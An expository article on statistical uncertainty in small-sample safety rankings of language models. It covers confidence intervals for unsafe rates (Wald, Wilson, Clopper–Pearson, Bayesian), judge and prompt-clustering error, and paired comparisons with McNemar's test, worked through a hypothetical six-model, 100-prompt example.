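# Statistical uncertainty in small-sample safety rankings of language models

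## Where the uncertainty in a safety ranking comes from

A safety benchmark is a set of prompts for testing whether a language model gives harmful responses. Researchers, developers and buyers use these benchmarks to compare models, often by ranking them by safety. Many of these rankings are based on a few hundred prompts or fewer, so two or three responses can decide which of two models ranks higher. Readers therefore need to know whether a gap in the ranking reflects a difference between the models or chance.

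### From prompts to a ranking

An evaluator collects prompts, mostly requests that a safe model should refuse or handle with care, and sends each one to every model. A judge, an automated grader that is usually a language model or a classifier, labels each response safe or unsafe. The evaluator then calculates each model's unsafe rate, the fraction of its responses labeled unsafe, and ranks the models by that rate, with lower rates counting as safer.

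*HELM Safety*, a leaderboard that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues published in 2024 at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, ranked 24 models by their average score on five benchmarks. The smallest benchmark had 100 prompts, and the largest had 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. On the four benchmarks that needed a judge, two language models graded the responses, and the team averaged their scores. The 100-prompt benchmark counted as much in the overall average as the bias benchmark, although chance moves a score on 100 prompts far more.

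In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% use the share of pass/fail outcomes as their main or only measure, typically with no margin of error. Nearly all (94%) acknowledge uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer that doesn't show whether the second- and third-ranked models might change places.

### The prompts as a sample

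The 100 prompts in a test stand for a much larger population of requests of that kind that users might type. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unseen "super-population", and the score as an estimate of the model's average over that population. Another draw of 100 prompts would give the same model a somewhat different unsafe rate.

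The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true value if the evaluator repeated the test with fresh prompts. It shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so halving it takes four times as many. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method designed to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) give an example in which 75 of 150 prompts draw an unsafe response, and the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Coverage is the share of repeated samples in which a method's interval actually contains the true value. If a nominal 95% method has an actual coverage of 80%, its intervals miss the true value in 20% of samples instead of 5%.

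A model's true score can mean its performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark or its performance across the wider universe of similar questions. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026) separates the two. Uncertainty intervals are larger for the wider universe because they also account for which questions happened to be included in the test, so two models may differ significantly on the fixed set but not across the wider universe. Anyone who uses a ranking to choose a model is assuming that it holds for the wider universe.

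Benchmark authors write and select their prompts rather than drawing them at random. Beyer and colleagues point out that the common sets consist largely of short, single-turn English requests with a repetitive structure. A thousand more such prompts would give a more precise estimate of the unsafe rate for short English requests, but no information about long conversations or other languages. The standard error does not include the uncertainty about these untested cases.

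### Four sources, and what more prompts do to each

An ordinary standard error is designed to measure the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Adding prompts reduces this uncertainty if the prompts are independent. But benchmarks often contain groups of related prompts, such as one request in several wordings or languages, and a model that fails one prompt in a group will probably fail the others. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he allowed for the grouping, which made the test about as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

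Responses also vary when the prompt stays the same, because language models choose words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the starting numbers for the random choices). A judge labeled each response as refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick the most likely next word, 5% to 12% did, partly because of tiny numerical differences in the hardware and partly because the judge labeled inconsistently. The effect on a model's unsafe rate is smaller than these figures suggest. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single response got the same label as the majority of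 all 20 in 92.5% of cases, and errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average.

Miller's framework puts prompt choice and response randomness into one formula. With *n* independent prompts and *K* responses to each,

variance of the estimated rate = (*B* + *W*/*K*) / *n*

where the variance is the square of the standard error. *B* stands for how much the model's chance of an unsafe response differs from prompt to prompt, and *W* for the average randomness of its responses to a single prompt. More prompts shrink both parts. Repeats shrink only *W*. If the chances run evenly from 0 to 1, a second response per prompt cuts the variance by a third and four responses cut it by half, but no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds. Lowering the temperature looks like a cheaper way to get rid of *W*. Miller advises against it, since it changes the behaviour under test and can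 enlarge *B*.

Error bars from rerunning the same prompts therefore leave out *B*. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, advises treating such intervals as lower bounds on the uncertainty.

Judge error only partly averages out. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) distinguishes random changes in a judge's verdict on the same item from systematic bias, which averaging does not remove. If a judge misses one unsafe response in five and never flags a safe one, a model with a true unsafe rate of 10% will score about 8% on 100 prompts and very close to 8% on 100,000. Such errors can be large. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples and found that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests, where someone is trying to make the model misbehave.

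Adding prompts does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from scoring choices, such as whether a half-refusal counts as unsafe, which judge to use and how to word its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had one judge model grade the same responses from six models under 12 differently worded instructions, all with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's unsafe rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's varied by only 2.1 percentage points. Because the wording affected the models unequally, several in the middle of the ranking changed places. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) covers 715,312 graded responses from 26 small models, and its rankings still shifted substantially depending on how ambiguous results were treated.

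Because of these last two sources, an interval that counts only the variation from sampling prompts can become less reliable as a test grows. More prompts narrow the interval, but around the result from one judge with one set of instructions. Messing measured this on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, using the average over three judges and five wordings as the true value. Ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and wording had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons, but coverage fell to 78% at 2,000.

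Differences between judge models can also add uncertainty to the results of small tests. In Messing's analysis of 141 responses from AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, differences between three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall score, compared with 20.8% for differences between items within a hazard category. The analysis was a demonstration on 36 prompts, so the exact shares will not carry over to other tests. It is still a reason to treat an interval based on prompts alone as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

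### Why safety tests are hard cases

Adding questions to a test reduces only part of the uncertainty. In one of Miller's worked examples, where scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, detecting a 3-percentage-point difference between two models 80% of the time requires 969 independent questions. According to Beyer and colleagues, commonly used safety datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, and researchers often cut them further, in some papers to 40 or 50.

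Prompt sets are small for good reasons. A useful prompt has to ask for something most developers would want a model to refuse, and even widely used sets contain doubtful cases, such as questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. Prompts in other languages need authors who speak those languages. Testing with attacks also takes more computing. One popular automated method for finding a wording that breaks a model's safeguards runs 256,000 passes through the model for each prompt at its default settings.

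Labelling responses also takes work, which grows with the number of models. The SimpleSafetyTests paper introduced the 100-prompt set in HELM Safety and labelled the responses of 15 models by hand, so each extra prompt would have required 15 more labels. Automated judges reduce this work, but some fail to grade some of the harmful material. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge on one especially harmful batch, it returned a usable grade for only 72.8% of the responses.

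The other difficulty is that the best models rarely fail. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026), Anthropic compares six of its models on single-turn requests about self-harm, disordered eating and elections. Their harmless rates all lie between 95.9% and 100%. On 300 election prompts that broke Anthropic's usage policy, run without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), five models scored 100% and the sixth scored 99.33%, or two failures. Anthropic prints the best scores in bold and warns that the bolding ignores the margin of error.

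When failures are rare, a perfect score is weak evidence of safety. A model with a true unsafe rate of 1% will pass 100 independent prompts without a failure 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100), and a model with a rate of 2% will do so 13% of the time. Harder tests spread models' scores out more, but the margins of error can also be wide. In Anthropic's multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, run without a system prompt, the share of appropriate responses ranged from 54% to 74% across models, with margins of error of 9 to 14 percentage points either way.

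### Six models and 100 prompts

In a hypothetical example, six models, A to F, each answer the same 100 prompts once, and a judge labels each response safe or unsafe. A leaderboard would list the models in order of their unsafe rates.

| Rank | Model | Unsafe responses | Unsafe rate | Gap to the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4 | 4% | 3 points |
| 2 | B | 7 | 7% | 2 points |
| 3 | C | 9 | 9% | 5 points |
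| 4 | D | 14 | 14% | 8 points |
| 5 | E | 22 | 22% | 9 points |
| 6 | F | 31 | 31% | – |

The printed list doesn't show which prompts each model failed, and comparisons between models depend on that. In this example the failures overlap heavily, because less safe models tend to also fail the prompts that safer models fail. Models A to E each fail exactly one prompt that no other model fails. All their other failures recur in every model further down the list. F, at the bottom, fails ten prompts that no other model fails.

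| Number of prompts | Models that fail them |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E and F |
| 3 | B, C, D, E and F |
| 2 | C, D, E and F |
| 5 | D, E and F |
| 8 | E and F |
| 10 | F only |
| 5 | one each by A, B, C, D and E alone |
| 64 | none |

In each pair, the safer model fails one prompt that the other passes. A and B both fail three prompts, A alone fails one, and B alone fails four. E and F both fail 21 prompts, E alone fails one, and F alone fails ten.

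The evenly spaced ranks from 1 to 6 don't show how much the models' results differ. B and C are separated by two responses, and A and F by 27. If the evaluator drew another 100 prompts from the same population, some of the five steps in the ranking might not reappear.

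## Putting an interval around one model's unsafe rate

Model A gave 4 unsafe responses to 100 prompts. An evaluator who reports 4% should also report the range of true unsafe rates consistent with that result. Statisticians have several formulas for this range, which give similar answers when a model fails often and differ most when it rarely fails, as the safest models do. All of the formulas assume that the judge's labels are correct, and accounting for judge error would usually widen the range.

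### The textbook formula

The usual choice is the normal approximation, also known as the Wald interval. If *x* of *n* responses are unsafe, the observed rate is *p* = *x*/*n* and the 95% interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The square root is the standard error. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. In a bell curve, 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard errors of the centre. For model F, the formula gives 31% plus or minus 9.1 points, or 21.9% to 40.1%.

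The formula gives results that can't be right when there are few failures. If a model has no unsafe responses to 100 prompts, *p* and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though 100 prompts can't prove that the model never fails. With one, two or three failures in 100, the lower limit is negative. Three failures give an interval from −0.3% to 6.3%.

A less obvious fault is that the observed rate sets both the centre and the width of the interval. A sample with unusually few failures therefore produces an interval that is both too low and too narrow. For a model with a true rate of 2%, 13% of tests have no failures and give an interval from 0% to 0%, which misses the true rate. Tests with eight or more failures also miss it, but they are very rare, so the "95%" interval has about 87% coverage, and nearly all its misses make the model look safer than it is.

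### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Beta intervals

In 1927 the statistician E. B. Wilson published an interval that avoids most of this. His method goes through the possible true rates and takes the standard error from each of them, instead of from the observed rate. A true rate stays in the interval if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of its standard errors. For model A, a true rate of 9% has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the observed 4% is 1.7 standard errors away and 9% stays in. A true rate of 10% has a standard error of 3 points, which puts 4% exactly 2 standard errors away, so 10% drops out. Solving for the two limits, with *z* = 1.96, gives

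(*x* + *z*²/2)/(*n* + *z*²) ± *z*/(*n* + *z*²) × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4)

For A this is 5.7% plus or minus 4.1 points, or 1.6% to 9.8%. The centre is above 4% because the formula in effect adds about two unsafe and two safe responses to the data. The simpler Agresti–Coull interval adds exactly two of each and then applies the textbook formula, which gives A 1.3% to 10.3%. Wilson's interval has the intended 95% coverage for the model with a true rate of 2%.

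The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities in place of the bell curve. Its lower limit is the true rate at which *x* or more failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the rate at which *x* or fewer would. Software finds them as percentiles of the Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

lower limit = 2.5th percentile of Beta(*x*, *n* − *x* + 1)

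upper limit = 97.5th percentile of Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x*)

If the prompts are independent, the interval's coverage is never below 95%. Guaranteeing this makes the interval somewhat wider, because failures come in whole numbers and coverage can't be exactly 95% for every true unsafe rate.

A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each true rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If all rates from 0% to 100% were equally plausible, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + *x*, 1 + *n* − *x*), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. For A, the updated distribution is Beta(5, 97) and the limits are 1.6% and 9.8%, the same as Wilson's to one decimal place. This is called a credible interval, meaning that, given the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside it.

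| Model | Unsafe rate | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0.2–7.8% | 1.6–9.8% | 1.1–9.9% |
| B | 7% | 2.0–12.0% | 3.4–13.7% | 2.9–13.9% |
| C | 9% | 3.4–14.6% | 4.8–16.2% | 4.2–16.4% |
| D | 14% | 7.2–20.8% | 8.5–22.1% | 7.9–22.4% |
| E | 22% | 13.9–30.1% | 15.0–31.1% | 14.3–31.4% |
| F | 31% | 21.9–40.1% | 22.8–40.6% | 22.1–41.0% |

The choice of formula hardly changes the interval for F, but it moves A's upper limit by two percentage points, half of A's observed rate. The intervals of neighbouring models overlap heavily, but overlap alone doesn't show whether two models differ, because they answered the same prompts.

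These widths are typical of small tests. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, calculated how many cases the Agresti–Coull interval needs to reach a given margin of error. She was studying the accuracy of text classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to unsafe rates. At a true rate of 5%, a margin of 5 percentage points either way requires 93 cases, and a margin of 2.5 points requires 314. At 10%, the numbers are 145 and 562.

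### When no response is unsafe

A test without failures still puts an upper limit on the unsafe rate. In the Clopper–Pearson method that limit is

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

which is the true rate at which *n* safe responses in a row would have a probability of 2.5%. For 100 prompts it is 3.6%, and Wilson's formula gives 3.7%. The usual alternatives give no limit at all. As *Scoring What Matters* (2026) points out, the bootstrap (a resampling method) and the Student interval, a small-sample version of the textbook formula, can both collapse to a single point at zero when every result is zero.

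An evaluator who only wants to know how high the unsafe rate could be can put the whole 5% error on one side. If none of the *n* responses is unsafe, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*, which is 3.0% for 100 prompts. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, uses this limit to check for false alarms. In a control condition with no real effect, 0 of 20 components set off the evaluator's signal. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% and calls the result safe only because this is below a 20% tolerance set in advance.

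By the same reasoning, a model must answer 299 independent prompts without a failure to put the one-sided limit below 1%, and 2,995 to put it below 0.1%. In Anthropic's test with 300 election prompts, the five models with perfect scores have Wilson intervals from 0% to 1.3%. The sixth model, which failed twice, has an interval from 0.2% to 2.4%, which overlaps with theirs.

Splitting a test into subgroups widens the interval. In *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, human raters found 13 safety failures in 360 cases, a rate of 3.6% with an exact interval from 1.9% to 6.1%. Claude accounted for 90 of those cases and 3 of the failures. Its rate is about the same, 3.3%, but its interval runs from 0.7% to 9.4%, about twice as wide.

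### How the methods perform in simulations

Measuring coverage requires knowing the true rate, so researchers use simulated tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT is the central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions) and counted how often each method's interval contained the true rate. They ran this 80,000-test experiment, then repeated it five times. The results also apply to unsafe rates, since an unsafe rate is 1 minus the success rate.

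At 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap was also unreliable. It draws thousands of new samples of the same size from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of their averages, so it can't account for failures that the original sample missed. For model A, it gives an interval of 1% to 8%, with an upper limit almost two percentage points below Wilson's. The Wilson and Beta intervals had close to 95% coverage at all four test sizes, while Clopper–Pearson intervals were wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta for a single model with independent questions.

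The Beta interval had an advantage in this experiment because the team drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution as its prior. When they drew the rates from narrower ranges, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests, which is safer than being too narrow. An average over all rates also hides how the intervals perform near zero, where safety results tend to fall.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) covered that region better. He simulated 12 true rates from 2% to 98%, seven of them within 10 points of either end, and ran 2,000 tests per condition.

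| Prompts | Normal approximation | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1% | 69.4% | 95.6% |
| 30 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 95.9% |
| 50 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 95.2% |
| 80 | 90.1% | 90.4% | 96.0% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 91.4% | 94.6% |

Arawjo also reports the worst coverage in any single condition, since averages can hide bad cases. It was 17% for the normal approximation, 81% for a Bayesian (Beta) interval, 91% for Wilson and 95% for Clopper–Pearson. Clopper–Pearson intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson intervals on average. The Bayesian interval's coverage can fall to about 81% because, with 10 prompts and a true rate of 2%, a single failure raises its lower limit to 2.3%. The interval therefore contains the true rate only when there are no failures, which happens 82% of the time.

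Arawjo recommends Wilson for pass/fail results, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends it for such results from software agents that attempt each task only a few times. Anglin prefers Agresti–Coull for its simplicity and regards Wilson and Clopper–Pearson as reasonable alternatives. For a safety test, Wilson is a sensible default, but Clopper–Pearson is better when understating the risk would have serious consequences.

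In 2024 Miller recommended the normal approximation and considered the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages, but he was writing about tests with a large number of questions. Two of the three benchmarks in his main example have 2,500 and 5,000. At that size the choice of method makes little difference. With 200 failures in 5,000 prompts, the normal approximation gives an interval of 3.5% to 4.5%, and the Wilson method gives 3.5% to 4.6%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold. They reply that the alternatives are just as easy to apply and no worse on large tests, and that nobody can say in advance how large is large enough.

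The reply understates the problem for safety tests, because the accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the expected number of failures, not just the number of prompts. A model with a true unsafe rate of 0.2% has a 14% chance of passing 1,000 prompts without a failure. The normal approximation then gives an interval of zero width at 0%, as can also happen with 100 prompts and a true rate of 2%.

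### Prompts that come in families

The formulas so far treat every prompt as an independent draw. Families of related prompts, such as one template filled in with different substances, break that assumption. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists use for grouped data. Let *s* be 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. Then

clustered standard error = √(SE² + *S*/*n*²)

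where SE is the ordinary standard error and *S* is the sum of (*sᵢ* − *p*)(*sⱼ* − *p*) over all ordered pairs of different prompts from the same family. At an unsafe rate of 14%, a pair in which both responses are unsafe adds 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. A pair with one unsafe and one safe response subtracts 0.12. If failures bunch together in certain families, *S* is positive and the standard error grows. If responses within a family are identical, each family counts as one observation.

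Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with Anthropic models. DROP, the reading test on which the standard error tripled, has about 16 questions per passage, and its exact factor was 3.05. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the factor was 1.88, so the 2,500 questions were worth about 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, it was only 1.10. The size of the correction depends on the benchmark, so evaluators need to calculate it for their own prompts.

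A formula from survey research gives a quick estimate, before the test, of how much grouping prompts into families increases the variance. If each family has *m* prompts and results within a family have correlation *ρ*, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), called the design effect. For 100 prompts made from 20 templates, with 5 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, so the test is as informative as 100/2.2, or about 45, independent prompts. If model D's 14% came from such a test, its Wilson interval would run from 6.7% to 26.9% instead of 8.5% to 22.1%.

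Adding new templates helps far more than writing more variants of the same ones, which helps very little. With 50 prompts per template, the test would have 1,000 prompts but only as much information as 64 independent prompts. Twenty templates with this correlation can never provide more information than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent prompts, however many variants the evaluator adds.

The clustered standard error has the same weakness as the textbook formula on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated grouped questions and found that, with few questions, intervals based on this standard error also contained the true rate less often than stated. A test with few families provides little data for estimating how much they differ, and when there are no failures, the clustered standard error is still zero.

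Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate failure rate for each family had the right coverage at every size. It draws 10,000 combinations of an overall rate and a degree of variation between families from a broad prior, then weights each combination by the probability that it would produce the failures observed in each family. It resamples the combinations using these weights, and the interval is the middle 95% of the resampled overall rates.

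Bowyer and colleagues knew of no ready-made non-Bayesian method for this case, but Anglin has since tested one. It uses the effective number of prompts in Wilson's formula, after reducing that number further to allow for the small number of families. In the example with 20 templates, this further reduction lowers the effective number from 45 to 40 and widens D's interval slightly, to between 6.4% and 27.9%. Anglin's simulations grouped texts by author, much as prompts are grouped by template, with 5 to 50 authors and an accuracy of 90%. With about 30 texts per author, an Agresti–Coull interval that ignored the grouping contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time. With both corrections, the figure was close to 95%. She tried only one level of correlation and one accuracy, so the result is less certain to hold for very low unsafe rates.

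Another option is a regression model that estimates the difficulty of each prompt. NIST applied this approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than methods without regression. It may help less on very small benchmarks, where Arawjo notes that the NIST team itself saw limits to any non-Bayesian method.

### Several responses to each prompt

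An evaluator who can't get more prompts may send each one several times. In Miller's variance formula, this shrinks *W* (the randomness of responses) but not *B* (the differences between prompts). With one response per prompt, *B* and *W* add up to *p*(1 − *p*), so the ordinary interval already accounts for both.

How much repeats help depends on the split between *B* and *W*, which can't be estimated from a single run. Model A's 4% could come from four prompts that always draw an unsafe response and 96 that never do, in which case *W* is zero and repeats don't make the estimate more precise. It could also come from a 4% chance of an unsafe response on every prompt. Then *B* is zero, and five responses to each of 100 prompts give as precise an estimate as one response to each of 500 prompts.

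Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the split for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. About 80% of the problems had the same outcome in all five runs. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. These figures come from code tests at a low temperature of 0.3, and *W* would probably be larger at higher temperatures.

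Safety failures also seem to concentrate in certain prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), each model answered each prompt three times. None of the three responses failed in 81.7% of prompt-model pairs, and a small subset of pairs accounted for most of the failures. But three safe responses don't show that a model will always respond safely to a prompt. If the chance of failure is 10%, all three will be safe 73% of the time. Repeats are the only way to find prompts on which a model fails occasionally, even where they barely narrow the interval for the overall rate.

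The worst mistake with repeated runs is to count them all as separate prompts. Zhou and colleagues found that this made intervals about half as wide as they should be for generalizing to new problems. For the fixed set of 99 problems, where only the randomness of the responses matters, the same intervals were about twice as wide as necessary. The design effect applies to five responses to one prompt as it does to any other family. With the median correlation in their data, 0.744, five responses to each of 100 prompts give about as much information as one response to each of 126 prompts. The simplest correct method is to average the responses to each prompt and calculate the standard error from those averages. On small tests, this method has the same faults as the normal approximation. Arawjo's software includes versions of Wilson's interval for repeated runs, but he has left their validation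 to later work.

Whether repeats are worth paying for depends on the cost of a new prompt. In Miller's notation, the best number of responses per prompt according to Zhou and colleagues is

√((*W*/*B*) × (cost of a new prompt / cost of a response))

In their data, *W*/*B* was about 0.28, so five responses per prompt would be the best choice only if a new prompt cost about 88 times as much as a response. Expert-written safety prompts could reach that ratio when an automated judge grades the responses, but are unlikely to when people grade them. Two or three responses per prompt are enough for a rough estimate of *B* and *W*.

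For multiple-choice tests without written-out reasoning, Miller suggests removing *W* by reading the model's probability for each answer instead of sampling one. This doesn't work for free-form responses, and his examples show that setting the temperature to zero is no substitute. Suppose a response depends on a single word, safe or unsafe, and the chance of the unsafe word is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the prompts. At the normal temperature, *B* is 1/12 and *W* is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always picks the more likely word, so each prompt fails either always or never. *W* drops to zero, but *B* triples to 1/4. The total for one response per prompt is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature zero, repeats can't reduce it.

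A lower temperature can also change the rate. If the chances run evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average is 67% at the normal temperature and 75% at zero. For safety tests, an unsafe rate that looks too low is more worrying. A model with a 10% chance of the unsafe word on every prompt would pass every prompt at temperature zero but fail one in ten in ordinary use.

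## Testing whether two models really differ

A test that compares models A and D prompt by prompt gives a p-value of about 0.006. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equally safe and the test's other assumptions held. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so the difference between A and D is significant. Many readers would miss this difference because the models' Wilson intervals overlap, with A's running from 1.6% to 9.8% and D's from 8.5% to 22.1%.

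In *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) list 25 common misinterpretations, including the belief that two estimates don't differ significantly if their confidence intervals overlap. In their example, the 95% intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but the p-value for the difference is 0.03. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, describes the same error as common in those fields.

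Checking whether two 95% confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of whether the models differ, because it allows for both estimates being wrong by their full margins in opposite directions. That is much less likely than one of them being wrong by that much. If two independent estimates have equal standard errors, their intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92 standard errors, but the difference is significant at the 5% level once the gap exceeds about 2.77 standard errors. Intervals that don't overlap therefore do show a significant difference, but when they overlap, the evaluator needs to compute a confidence interval for the difference itself.

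### The standard error of a difference

If two models answered different prompts, or if a developer published only total scores, the evaluator has to treat the results as independent. The variances then add up:

unpaired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard errors for A and D are 2.0 and 3.5 percentage points, which combine to 4.0 for the difference. The 95% interval for the 10-point difference is therefore 2.2 to 17.8 points. It excludes zero, so even this method shows a difference between the two models, although their individual intervals overlap.

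All six models answered the same prompts, which allows a more precise comparison. A draw of unusually hard prompts raises both models' unsafe rates, and much of the increase cancels when the evaluator subtracts one rate from the other. In a paired comparison, each prompt scores 1 if only the second model fails it, −1 if only the first does, and 0 if they agree. If *u* is the share of prompts on which the models disagree and *d* is the difference between their rates, then

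paired standard error = √((*u* − *d*²)/*n*)

A and D disagree on 12 of 100 prompts, so the standard error is √((0.12 − 0.01)/100), or 3.3 points. Miller gives a form that shows where the gain comes from:

paired standard error = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × *r* × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two models' results across prompts. The more their failures coincide, the more the last term removes.

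| Pair | Difference | Correlation | Unpaired 95% interval | Paired 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 10 points | 0.36 | 2.2 to 17.8 | 3.5 to 16.5 |
| E and F | 9 points | 0.74 | −3.2 to 21.2 | 2.7 to 15.3 |

The paired interval for the difference between E and F excludes zero, so the difference is significant. It would not be if the samples were independent, because E's own interval, 15.0% to 31.1%, contains F's observed rate of 31%.

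Miller calls this gain in precision "free" because results usually correlate even between unrelated models. He asks developers to publish paired standard errors and correlations alongside their scores. The gain can be large when two models are very similar. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) compared language models with versions of themselves that are cheaper to run. If both models score about 50% and disagree on about 10% of questions, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error of the difference about 2.2 times too large. Randomness in the responses weakens the correlation, since it affects each model separately. In the unusual case where each model tends to fail the prompts that the other passes, the correlation is negative and the paired interval is wider than the unpaired one.

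These intervals rely on the normal approximation, which is weak on small tests. If two models fail exactly the same prompts, the paired standard error is zero. Two models that disagree on 5% of prompts on average will show no disagreement in 21% of 30-prompt tests. An interval by the statistician Robert Newcombe avoids this problem by combining the two models' Wilson limits and adjusting for their correlation. For A and D, it gives 3.2 to 17.8 points. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports Newcombe intervals together with p-values from McNemar's test, a good practice for small safety tests to follow.

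When prompts come in families, the evaluator should calculate the clustered standard error from the prompt-by-prompt differences.

### McNemar's exact test

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired yes-or-no results in 1947. It starts from a table of how the two models did on each prompt.

| | D safe | D unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A safe** | 85 | 11 |
| **A unsafe** | 1 | 3 |

The evaluator sets aside the 88 prompts on which the models agree, because they contain no information about which model is safer, and keeps the 12 on which they disagree. If A and D were equally safe, each would be equally likely to be the one that failed on any of these 12 prompts, so the outcomes can be treated as 12 coin tosses. Twelve tosses have 4,096 equally likely sequences. One of them has no failures by A, and 12 have exactly one, so the probability that A fails at most once is 13/4,096,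 or 0.0032. The evaluator doubles this because an equally lopsided result in D's favor would have been just as surprising, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0063.

Kübler and colleagues leave out the doubling because they are only testing whether a modified model has become worse. This is legitimate if the evaluator chose the direction before seeing the results. A ranking calls for the two-sided test because either model could turn out safer.

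The exact test can't give a significant result with fewer than six disagreements. Even if five disagreements all go against the same model, the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Models A and B disagree on five prompts, which split four to one, so the p-value is 0.375.

This strictness is a drawback of the exact test. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) calculated how often five versions of the test wrongly report a difference at a 5% threshold, across 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact test's false-positive rate averaged 2.0% and never exceeded 3.7%, so it missed real differences unnecessarily. They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed from the two-sided p-value. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5% in every scenario, although this is not mathematically guaranteed. The mid-p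 value is 0.0034 for A and D, and 0.22 for A and B.

McNemar's original test compares (*b* − *c*)²/(*b* + *c*) with a chi-square distribution, where *b* and *c* are the two counts of disagreements. Fagerland and colleagues found that its false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. They advise against the version with a continuity correction, which subtracts 1 from the gap between *b* and *c* and is as strict as the exact test. Researchers still use it, for instance in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026). For safety rankings, the mid-p test is the better default, and the exact test suits cases where a false claim of difference would be harmful. With either test, 0.05 is a threshold for a single planned comparison, so testing all 15 pairs of the six models requires a stricter one.

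### The probability that one model is safer

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the two models are equally safe, so it can't also be the probability that they are. A p-value of 0.006 therefore doesn't mean that A has a 99.4% chance of being safer than D. Bayesian methods can give such a probability, but they require a prior.

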